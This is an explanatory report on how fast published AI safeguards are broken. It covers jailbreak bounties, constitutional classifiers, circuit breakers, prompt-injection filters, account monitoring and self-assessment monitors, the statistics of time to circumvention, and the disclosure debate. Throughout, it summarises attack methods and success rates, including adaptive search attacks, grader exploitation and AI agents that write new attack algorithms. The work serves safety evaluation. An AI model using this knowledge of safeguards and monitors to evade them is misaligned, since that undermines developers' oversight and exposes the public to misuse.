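# How quickly published AI safety defenses are broken, and what that implies for disclosure

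## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the argument for secrecy

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software and answer advanced questions in biology and chemistry, and some people try to use them to do harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Researchers and attackers have broken many of these safeguards within hours, days or months. Developers also publish accounts of how their safeguards work, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of AI risk, notes that they "vary widely" in how much they share. People disagree about whether the published detail speeds up the breaks, and about whether it helps attackers more than it helps everyone else.

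### The layers of a safeguard

Some safeguards are built into the model and others are added around it. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which is the product a developer builds with it. The same model can therefore have weak or strong protection. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the general-use version, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

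The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past safeguards, can defeat it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks succeeded against a version of Claude protected only by its training. Training has improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

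Developers use classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to screen what goes into or comes out of a model and block what they score as harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to allow. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude helps write many example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic adds translations and variants in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on the whole collection. Using classifiers on both input and output cut the success rate of the jailbreak prompts tested from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

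That cost and the delay that comes with it largely explain how developers arrange their classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on a sensitive subject, and a slower reasoning model that examines flagged conversations and blocks dangerous answers. On a deliberately hard set of test cases, this two-stage system caught 94.8% of the risky biology material and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity material. OpenAI has also added classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and can pause a reply while the model is generating it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, recommends such classifiers as a cheaper alternative to screening text.

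A user can also split a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent, so developers monitor accounts as well as single messages. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold and may then tighten the blocking, restrict certain capabilities or ban the user. Anthropic has begun to have Claude grade its own conversations by appending a short instruction after each reply that asks for a safety assessment. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that on Claude Fable 5 this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Monitoring needs records, and for Fable 5 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes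 this change as costly with customers.

Access limits restrict who can use a model's riskiest abilities. Under its default settings, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, code showing that an attacker could use a software flaw. OpenAI reports that the figure was 92% for vetted security professionals in a programme named Daybreak Blue.

Developers stack these layers, which they call defense in depth, because no single layer stops every attack. This works only if the layers fail on different prompts, which is why OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by UK AISI (the British government institute that tests advanced models), adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures effective as new attacks appear.

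### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. How much it matters depends on which blocked requests it lets through. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how far into the blocked range they reach.

Suppose the maker of a cooking assistant wants it never to give out a recipe containing peanuts and, to be safe, blocks every recipe containing nuts. A prompt that gets an almond cake recipe is a minor jailbreak, because that recipe was blocked only as a safety margin. A prompt that gets a peanut brittle recipe and works for nothing else is a narrow jailbreak. A prompt that gets any peanut recipe the user asks for is a universal jailbreak.

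Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, partly because they save attackers from having to find a new jailbreak for each request. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, according to OpenAI, and finding a new jailbreak for each one would soon become impractical. But it isn't always clear whether a jailbreak is universal. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers in February 2025, four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because it needed changes from question to question.

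Whether a safeguard counts as broken can depend on how a finding is labeled. Before Fable 5 came out, outside testers spent an estimated 1,000 hours on it in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for the flaws they report. SC Media reported that they found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks but no universal ones, so the safeguards had been broken only if task-specific jailbreaks count. Shortly after the launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak, but Anthropic said it was not a real one (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). That same week, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had gotten the model to identify software flaws, and Anthropic shut off access for all users until July 1, 2026. Anthropic classified the Amazon finding as minor, arguing that much weaker models could do the same work.

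Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's responses. In the kitchen example, the attacker types requests and notes which ones the assistant refuses. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full design and internals, and can calculate on a private computer how the peanut filter will score any sentence before sending it. Much professional testing falls in between. For example, OpenAI gave the British institute "grey box" access to GPT-5.6, which included the exact wording of its policies and live feedback on how the classifiers labelled each message.

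An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense, using what is known about it. For example, someone who has read that the cooking assistant's filter works from a list of ingredient names might ask for satay, using the name of the dish instead of an ingredient. Trying a stock list of old tricks would not be adaptive. Adaptive attacks don't require white-box access, since a patient attacker can learn a good deal from refusals alone, but every published detail gives the attacker more to use.

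### Five levels of disclosure

Talk of "publishing a defense" runs together very different acts. A developer can disclose:

1. That a safeguard exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 25% for how precisely it defined its deployment measures, because its framework mentioned safety training and input and output filters with little further detail.
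2. What the developer wants it to block. For Fable 5, Anthropic published a long list in four categories, running from prohibited uses such as ransomware, through two grades of work that serves both attackers and defenders, to benign tasks such as debugging.
3. Its architecture and training method. The papers on Constitutional Classifiers and on Google's probes belong here.
4. Its weights, thresholds and training data, meaning the learned numbers inside a classifier, the scores at which it blocks, and the examples it learned from. With these an outsider can rebuild the safeguard or run a copy of it.
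5. Its known breaks. After the 2025 public challenge Anthropic described the general kinds of attack that had worked.

A single document can be partly at level 3 and partly at level 4. Zhang and colleagues explain how self-assessment works and give its error rates, but they present the instruction that triggers it only "for illustration", as an approximation of the real text. Developers can also reach level 5 without level 4. The GPT-5.6 system card, for example, reported that British testers had found universal jailbreaks but did not disclose the classifiers' thresholds.

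Disclosure also varies by audience. UK AISI recommends that developers share their full justification for a safeguard with relevant third parties and consider posting a redacted version publicly. OpenAI's arrangement with the institute fits that pattern. As a trusted tester, UK AISI saw the exact policy wording and live classifier labels, while the public got a summary at roughly level 3.

### The argument for secrecy

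Developers who withhold details usually explain why in a single sentence. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) outlines the company's safeguards "while holding back sensitive details that could help bad actors". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a summary of an internal safeguards report and kept the rest private, partly because it contained information that might be useful to attackers.

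In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), three computer scientists at New York University, concede that hiding the design of a system that already uses the best available protections may technically make it harder to attack, because attackers must first work out what they are facing. They object to relying on secrecy, which security engineers call security by obscurity. Relying on it goes against Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

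Spelled out, the argument for secrecy has four steps:

1. Attackers break published defenses quickly.
2. Publication makes those defenses fall sooner than they otherwise would.
3. The harm from their falling sooner exceeds what defenders gain from publication.
4. So developers should withhold the details of their safeguards.

The evidence for Step 1 is a record of when each defense became available to attack, when someone first demonstrated a break, and how many hours, dollars and skilled people that took. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes gathering such evidence before release, by having testers try to evade the safeguards and plotting how much effort each tester needs. A published defense that lasted a long time would count against Step 1, but only if people had seriously tried to break it.

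Even if every published defense were broken quickly, that would not establish step 2, since unpublished defenses may be broken just as fast. The best test would give equally skilled attackers the same safeguard, share its details with only some of them, and compare how long each group takes to break it. Failing that, one can check accounts of actual breaks to see whether the attacker used anything the developer had published. If a break needed only black-box access, secrecy would probably not have delayed it. OpenAI believes that its own testers found jailbreaks in Astra more easily because they could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Those testers had access to the inside of a running system, so their experience leaves open whether a paper on the training method, at level 3, would help an attacker to a comparable degree.

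Step 3 is to weigh harms and benefits that differ in kind. Estimating the harm requires knowing how many people with bad intentions use a break before the developer fixes it, and what they gain that they couldn't get elsewhere. If they could get the same thing elsewhere, the harm can be zero. When Anthropic checked the Amazon finding, every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Evidence of benefit would include flaws that outsiders found and reported because they could study the design, safeguards that other developers built from a published method, and better decisions that governments or customers made because they knew what a safeguard could do. Most of these are hard to count, and harms that never happened are even harder to count.

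Step 4 follows only for details that satisfy steps 2 and 3, which might include thresholds but not the general method. It also depends on whether developers can keep those details secret. If the details leak, or attackers can reconstruct a classifier's boundary by sending it enough requests, withholding them hampers defenders and barely slows attackers. Developers also have alternatives to full secrecy. They can show the details only to vetted testers or, if the detail is a known break, publish it after allowing time for repair. Software researchers do the latter under coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells the developer privately. Evidence that either option keeps most of the benefit of publication with little extra risk would undercut step 4 even if the first three steps were true.

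## How time to circumvention is measured

Time to circumvention is the time or effort between a defense becoming available to attack and its first demonstrated break. Researchers can measure it in calendar days, hours of attackers' work, queries sent or money spent. They also have to decide when the count starts and what kind of break ends it. Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are a good example because the company reported the effort behind failed attempts as well as successful ones.

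### The prototype test and the public demo

Anthropic tested a prototype before publishing the method. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

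Anthropic estimated participants' hours from its usage logs rather than timing them directly. It divided the logs into short intervals, counted every interval in which a person sent a query, and chose the interval length that best fitted the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 3,000 hours, which is near the low end of that range, but Anthropic warns that people may have overstated their hours in the survey.

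On February 3, 2025, Anthropic announced the method and opened a public demo in which users tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported 339 participants, about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats, but those totals include only people who passed at least one level. Counting everyone who tried, there were 13,960 users, more than 10,000 hours and more than 800,000 chats.

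### One break on four clocks

Calendar time is a poor measure of a defense's strength because it doesn't account for how many people are attacking. The prototype lasted two months and the demo system five days, about a twelvefold difference, even though attackers spent nearly the same number of hours on each. Calendar time is still the right measure for a developer who wants to know whether a repair will arrive in time.

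Measuring hours of attack accounts for the number of attackers, but those hours can be counted in two ways. The 3,700 hours are the total for all 339 participants. In January 2026, Anthropic reported later tests of its own version of the first-generation classifiers, in which participants found four universal jailbreaks after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. That average leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so the difference between the two figures does not show that the defense collapsed.

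The time needed to break a defense also depends on what the attacker already knows. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the British government's testing team needed ten minutes for one model, because it already knew a public attack that worked, and over seven hours for a model released six months later. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric".

Queries are easy to count, and they matter to a developer that monitors accounts, since each one is a chance to notice the attacker. By this measure, the demo's universal jailbreak took 300,000 chats, or 800,000 with everyone included. But queries differ greatly in how much computation they take. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) gave three kinds of attack the same limit of ten queries and added up the computation each one used. Against one mid-sized open model, an attack with ready-made templates used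 about 23 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt to reach a 50% success rate, while an attack that searched through the model's internals used about 400 trillion. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring jailbreaks by their "work factor", the term cryptographers use for the computation an adversary needs to break a cipher. That would put automated attacks on a common scale, but it leaves out human labour, such as inventing the template, which was most of what Anthropic's participants put in.

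Money could in principle combine all of these. The demo's prizes came to $55,000, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, but Anthropic chose that amount, so it reveals little about what the attack cost the people who found it. The other approach is to estimate what an attacker would spend. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, estimates the cost of searching through a stock of known techniques, using each model's charges per query. For one model's cybersecurity safeguards, the estimate is $581 if the attacker screens candidates cheaply first and $6,200 if not. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

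### Where the clock starts and stops

The demo was announced and opened to the public on the same day, but testers had already been attacking prototypes for months, so that day is not a clear starting point. Timm and colleagues date the first deployment of Constitutional Classifiers to May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, so measuring from commercial release would put the universal jailbreak about three months before the start. Measuring from the release of code would be fair to attackers who need to run a defense themselves, but it gives no start date if the developer keeps the code private.

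The choice of end point changes the figure more. If one forbidden answer counts as a break, all 339 counted participants broke the demo system, about one for every 11 hours of effort. If a break means passing all eight levels, the first came on day six. If it means a universal jailbreak, one occurred within seven days of launch, but dating it by its public report would put it at ten days. On February 9, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that somebody had passed all eight levels but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found", as the technology news site The Decoder (2025) reported. On February 13, Anthropic announced that there had been one.

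Leike also put the effort up to that point at about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages. Anthropic published the same rounded totals after the demo closed, so they are too coarse to show how much of the work came before the first success and how much came after.

Some of this difficulty comes from treating circumvention as a yes-or-no outcome when it is a matter of degree. A graded measure such as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale avoids this problem, but measuring how quickly defenses are broken still requires choosing the grade at which a defense counts as broken and using that grade for every defense compared.

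### How much the two tests can support

The two results are little evidence that the public version was weaker than the prototype, as a simple model shows. Suppose breaks arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour of attack, regardless of who is attacking or how long they have been trying. The number of breaks in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λT).

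In the prototype test T was at least 3,000 and there were no universal jailbreaks. Take the highest plausible rate to be the one at which an empty test would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−3,000λ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.001

If 3,000 hours of testing produce no break, then with 95% confidence a break takes at least about 1,000 hours on average. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so dividing the hours by three gives the bound. Anthropic's best estimate of 4,720 hours would raise the bound to about 1,600 hours.

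The demo had one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, so the best estimate is 3,700 hours per break. A 95% interval around it leaves out 2.5% at each end. Write m for the number of breaks one would expect in 3,700 hours. At the low end, m is so small that even one break would be a 2.5% surprise:

1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 0.0253

At the high end, m is so large that seeing one break or none would be a 2.5% surprise:

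e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.57

Dividing 3,700 by each value gives a range of about 660 to 146,000 hours per break. The range is wide because it is based on a single event.

Every value from 1,000 to 146,000 hours per break fits both tests. If the two tests shared one rate, the single break was equally likely to fall in any of the 6,700 hours, so it had a 55% chance of falling in the demo. A break in the demo therefore gives no reason to think that the second system was weaker.

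A different end rule changes the picture. Here is the demo under three of them, still at 3,700 hours:

| What counts as a break | Breaks | Hours per break | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | 660 to 146,000 |
| A universal or borderline-universal jailbreak | 2 | 1,850 | 510 to 15,300 |
| Answers to all eight questions by any means | 4 | 925 | 360 to 3,400 |

The prototype's participants failed even by the loosest of these rules, since no report got all ten answers at half detail. The fairer comparison may therefore be no successes in the prototype test against four in the demo. If the success rate per hour was the same in both tests, all four successes would fall in the demo about 9% of the time, or 4% of the time if the prototype test took 4,720 hours. This suggests that the demo was easier, which might be because it had eight questions instead of ten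 and an automated grader that told participants at once whether an answer was good enough. The prototype was also too strict for ordinary use, as Anthropic estimates that it would have refused 44% of normal traffic.

### Why the rate isn't constant

The demo is evidence against a constant rate. If effort was even across the week and successes came at random, the chance that all four successes would fall in the last two of the seven days is (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. But participants had to work their way up through the levels, learning as they went. On the third day, Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, which probably drew more effort and better attackers.

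The measured time also depends on who is attacking. Anthropic later ran a bounty on a cheaper two-stage version of its classifiers, and participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Another thousand hours of attempts by the bounty's participants might have revealed very little about what those experts could do.

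New attack methods can change the rate suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute has since built a fully automated attack that beats Constitutional Classifiers while seeing only whether the system blocks each input, so hours of human effort no longer measure the work every attacker has to do. The rate also jumps when someone shares a working jailbreak, because others can simply copy it, and falls again when the developer fixes the flaw. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo, so fixes did not affect the rate there.

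The 1,000-hour bound therefore applies to people like the prototype's participants, using the methods they had. It can't be assumed to hold for a state intelligence service or for next year's attackers.

### Prizes and graders

In both tests, a grader decided when someone had succeeded. For the prototype, Anthropic had a language model compare each answer with a checklist based on what an unguarded model would say. Anthropic paid for answers that scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. By that standard, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions. When Anthropic required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five.

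Participants got many of the high scores by exploiting the grader. They reworded questions into nearly harmless ones, or drew out long, rambling answers that happened to mention many items on the checklist. So the half-detail standard probably overstates how much dangerous help people got. The stricter count may understate it, because participants were paid once they reached half detail and had little reason to continue.

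The decision whether to count one report affects the statistics even more. The report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to a programming error that sent the user up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the text. Anthropic didn't count it, which is reasonable if the question is whether the classifiers work, but it doesn't matter to an attacker which component failed. Counting it changes the prototype's score to one break in 3,000 hours, with an interval of about 540 to 118,000 hours, which is nearly the same as the demo's.

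The demo's grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on the fourth question, but Anthropic found that only 0.26% of all submissions would have come out differently on a rerun. Having a grader at all distorted the results more, because a real attacker can check a weapon recipe only by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult.

Prizes affect who takes part and what they look for. For its later tests, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted the money towards universal jailbreaks, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with their checklists. Each change is sensible, but a difference in discovery time between an older system and a newer one is now partly due to changes in the contest.

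### Defenses that nobody has broken yet

Some defenses will still be unbroken when data collection ends. Statisticians call such cases censored. In a medical study, for example, researchers know only that a patient who is alive at the end survived at least that long. Leaving unbroken defenses out of the average time to circumvention makes defenses look weaker than they are, while treating them as unbreakable makes defenses look stronger.

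Published papers handle this in different ways. Ehghaghi and colleagues record an infinite cost when an attack fails to reach a 50% success rate within its ten queries. An infinite cost therefore means only that the attacker ran out of budget, and one of their models gets that score against an attack that succeeded on 42% of the test requests. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to report a lower bound on the cost, as in the prototype calculation above. Their bound covers only the fixed techniques they searched, not attacks that adjust to a target's responses, so an attacker using one of those might succeed at a much lower cost.

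The same arithmetic applies to announcements. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the successor system as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" after over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Dividing the hours by three gives a bound of about 580 hours per break, which is weaker than the prototype's. A comparison with the older classifiers is also inconclusive. Anthropic counted four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against them. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time.

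Anthropic puts more weight on a looser measure, the number of jailbreaks that answer more than five of the eight questions, because these are common enough to compare. The older system had 13 such jailbreaks, or 0.019 per thousand queries, and its successor had one, or 0.005 per thousand. This fourfold improvement may well be real, but if the two systems were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the successor would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

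These figures at least include how much effort went into breaking the defense. When a developer announces that nobody has broken a defense but omits how many people tried, for how long and for what reward, readers can't use the claim to set any bound on the time to circumvention.

### Breaks that nobody reports

A public record also misses breaks that people keep private. Criminals have good reason to keep them secret, since reporting one could lead to a fix. Well-meaning testers often don't publish theirs either. Davies describes the British team finding attacks, reporting them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helping the companies fix them, but much of that work never gets a public date. A footnote mentions the universal jailbreaks that experts found in Anthropic's two-stage system but gives no date or number of hours.

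A defense may have been broken before the first public break, so using that date can make the defense seem to have lasted longer than it did. Other missing data makes defenses look weaker than they were, because people who attack one for a week without success seldom write it up, and the recorded effort leaves out their hours. Nobody knows which error is larger. A developer can reduce the error in recorded effort by logging all attempts, as Anthropic did, but only attackers can reveal earlier breaks they didn't report.

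## How fast defenses published in research papers were broken

Researchers began publishing defenses and breaking each other's before chatbots, with image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can alter a picture very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to prevent this. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a batch of defenses from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues attacked another batch. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts eight defenses broken in the first study and thirteen in the second. In total, it counts over thirty peer-reviewed image defenses that later work showed to be ineffective.

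*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2020 study as finding that attacks older than a defense often defeated it once someone tuned them properly.

### Circuit breakers

The best-known case for language models is circuit breakers, or representation rerouting, a defense that Zou and colleagues published in June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They retrained a model so that its activations get scrambled whenever they start to resemble those behind a harmful answer, which makes the answer incoherent. They said that this worked "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". They also reported that no attack made through ordinary text succeeded against Cygnet, a chat model from the company Gray Swan that used the method.

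Peng and colleagues write that representation rerouting was "publicly broken within hours of release", but they don't describe the break. They probably mean the model Cygnet. A reader's comment under Thompson and Sklar's *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024) says that someone jailbroke Cygnet in three hours, and links to a social media post from July 17, 2024. The paper had been public for weeks by then, so the "hours" count from when people could first chat with the model. In their own testing, the developers had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, and the experienced jailbreakers they invited had struggled.

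Later attacks on circuit breakers had very different success rates. On July 22, 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported 100% success with a white-box attack that changes the numbers the model computes from its input. In October, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) reported 10 successes on 520 requests, about 2%, using gibberish strings optimized against the same model without the defense. We can infer little from the 100% rate about attackers who have only a chat window, or from the 2% rate about attackers who study the defense.

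Thompson and Sklar's own attack fell somewhere in between. They got past circuit breakers with the fourth variation they tried, but they tested only one request, and a commenter objected that this doesn't show how much extra work the defense causes an attacker. Their other finding may matter more, because a model can resist more attacks simply by refusing more requests of every kind. On harmless prompts written to look suspicious, circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5%.

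### Half an hour with a chat window

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) tested whether skilled people could break four defenses using only chat access: circuit breakers, Cygnet, latent adversarial training (LAT) and DeRTa. LAT trains a model to behave well while its activations are under attack, and DeRTa trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three professional testers could try in turn, with up to 30 minutes each.

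| Defense | Automated attacks | Human testers | Minutes per success | Minutes per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 | 42 |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% | 16.5 | 29 |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 | 27 |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 | 17 |

The automated figures count a request as answered if any of six attacks succeeded, except for Cygnet, where the zero comes from the defenders' paper. The last column is a rough estimate that adds half an hour for every request on which the testers failed. This changes the order of the defenses. Successful attacks on circuit breakers were quick, but so many attempts failed that, by this estimate, circuit breakers took the longest of the four to break.

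The automated tests also ranked the defenses wrongly. Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks but worse against human attackers. One reason is that the automated attacks had to fit into a single message, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took several. Part of the gap between the columns therefore comes from allowing people to send more than one message, which any real chatbot user can do.

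Li and colleagues also tested unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. The testers spent 240 hours trying to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model treated with an unlearning method called RMU. Their success rate on the 43 questions was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, even though the testers had no technical training in biosecurity. They worked only through conversation, without using the access to the model's internals that a downloader would have.

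### *The Attacker Moves Second*

The widest test came in October 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues got past 12 defenses, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). Only two, circuit breakers and a method called RPO, faced jailbreaks. The other ten faced prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different problems, but the defenses against them use the same methods (extra prompting, retraining and filters) and are tested in similar ways.

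Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first used gradients, calculated from the model's internals, to find changes to the input that would help the attack. The second was a language model trained by trial and error and given the method section of each defense's paper. The third was a search program in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was a crowd of people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

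Eight of the defenses were tested against both a fixed, ready-made attack and the search program. The figures below are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a retrained model.

| Defense | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
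| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The query counts exclude scenarios where the search failed after 800 queries, so they slightly understate how many queries the attack needs, especially against PIGuard. PIGuard was the hardest filter in the table to bypass, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

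The attacker trained by trial and error carried out all the attacks on the remaining defenses, except for some gradient attacks on RPO. It succeeded in every case tested against circuit breakers and StruQ, another retraining method. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key to check whether incoming text has hijacked the model. Its developers had reported that it missed almost nothing, but the attacker got past it every time.

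The results varied by model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. So some of these defenses make attacks harder, at least for this attacker and budget. The human competitors did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best single competitor succeeded in 75%.

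In the one direct comparison, information about the defense made attacks more successful. The defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. On a Llama model, the search reached a 76% success rate against MELON without information about the defense and 95% with the paper and code. The human competitors didn't know which defenses were in place, or whether there were any.

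### AI agents that break defenses

Most of these attacks still needed experts to set them up. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break image defenses on their own, given each defense's paper and code. Their agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defenses rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of 51 real implementations. The best agent on the real implementations broke 21% of them. Giving an agent the published paper that explained how to break a defense didn't significantly improve its results.

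A year later, attack results were much better. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and told them to write better ones, run them, study the scores and repeat. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI. On 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best human-designed algorithm got past the filter 47.5% of the time. Two independent runs of 100 rounds each produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%.

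The researchers then attacked Meta SecAlign with algorithms that agents had developed on three unrelated models. The best algorithm succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method after tuning. Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, did as well at this as Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker wouldn't need an account with a company that might notice.

The attacks required little computation. Each trial in the filter experiment was limited to 10^15 arithmetic operations, so 100 rounds used at most 10^17. A high-end data-center chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the trials would take less than two minutes at full speed, or perhaps ten minutes at realistic speeds. Running the agent itself would probably take more computation than the trials. Using a finished algorithm took up to 3 × 10^17 operations per attack.

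These are white-box attacks, so they don't carry over directly to a closed commercial system. The agents mostly recombined published methods. When Claude started with only one old algorithm and the internet instead of the full library, it produced far weaker attacks.

### The dates side by side

The table below gives only the month where the exact day is uncertain. "Near 0%" is Li and colleagues' description of the results the defenders had reported on standard benchmarks.

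| Defense | Published | Break published | Gap | What attackers had | Defenders' rate | Attackers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnet | June 2024 | July 17, 2024 | Weeks from paper; reportedly 3 hours from release | Chat | 0% | One jailbreak |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | July 22, 2024 | Weeks | Full internals | Near 0% | 100% |
| LAT | July 2024 | August 2024 | About 1 month | Chat | Near 0% | 75% |
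| DeRTa | July 2024 | August 2024 | About 1 month | Chat | Near 0% | 88% |
| Meta SecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | About 3 months | Agent's responses | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | 2025 | October 2025 | Under 10 months | Method section, model's scores | Near 0% missed | Over 80% |
| CaMeL, strict version | March 2025 | None by July 2026 | Over 15 months | Public design | Secure by design | 0% |

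The time between a defense's publication and its published break mostly reflects when someone tried to break it and finished writing the paper. *The Attacker Moves Second* broke StruQ 20 months after its release in February 2024, but nothing suggests that StruQ resisted 20 months of attacks. Circuit breakers appear in the same study 16 months after publication, even though other people had broken them within weeks.

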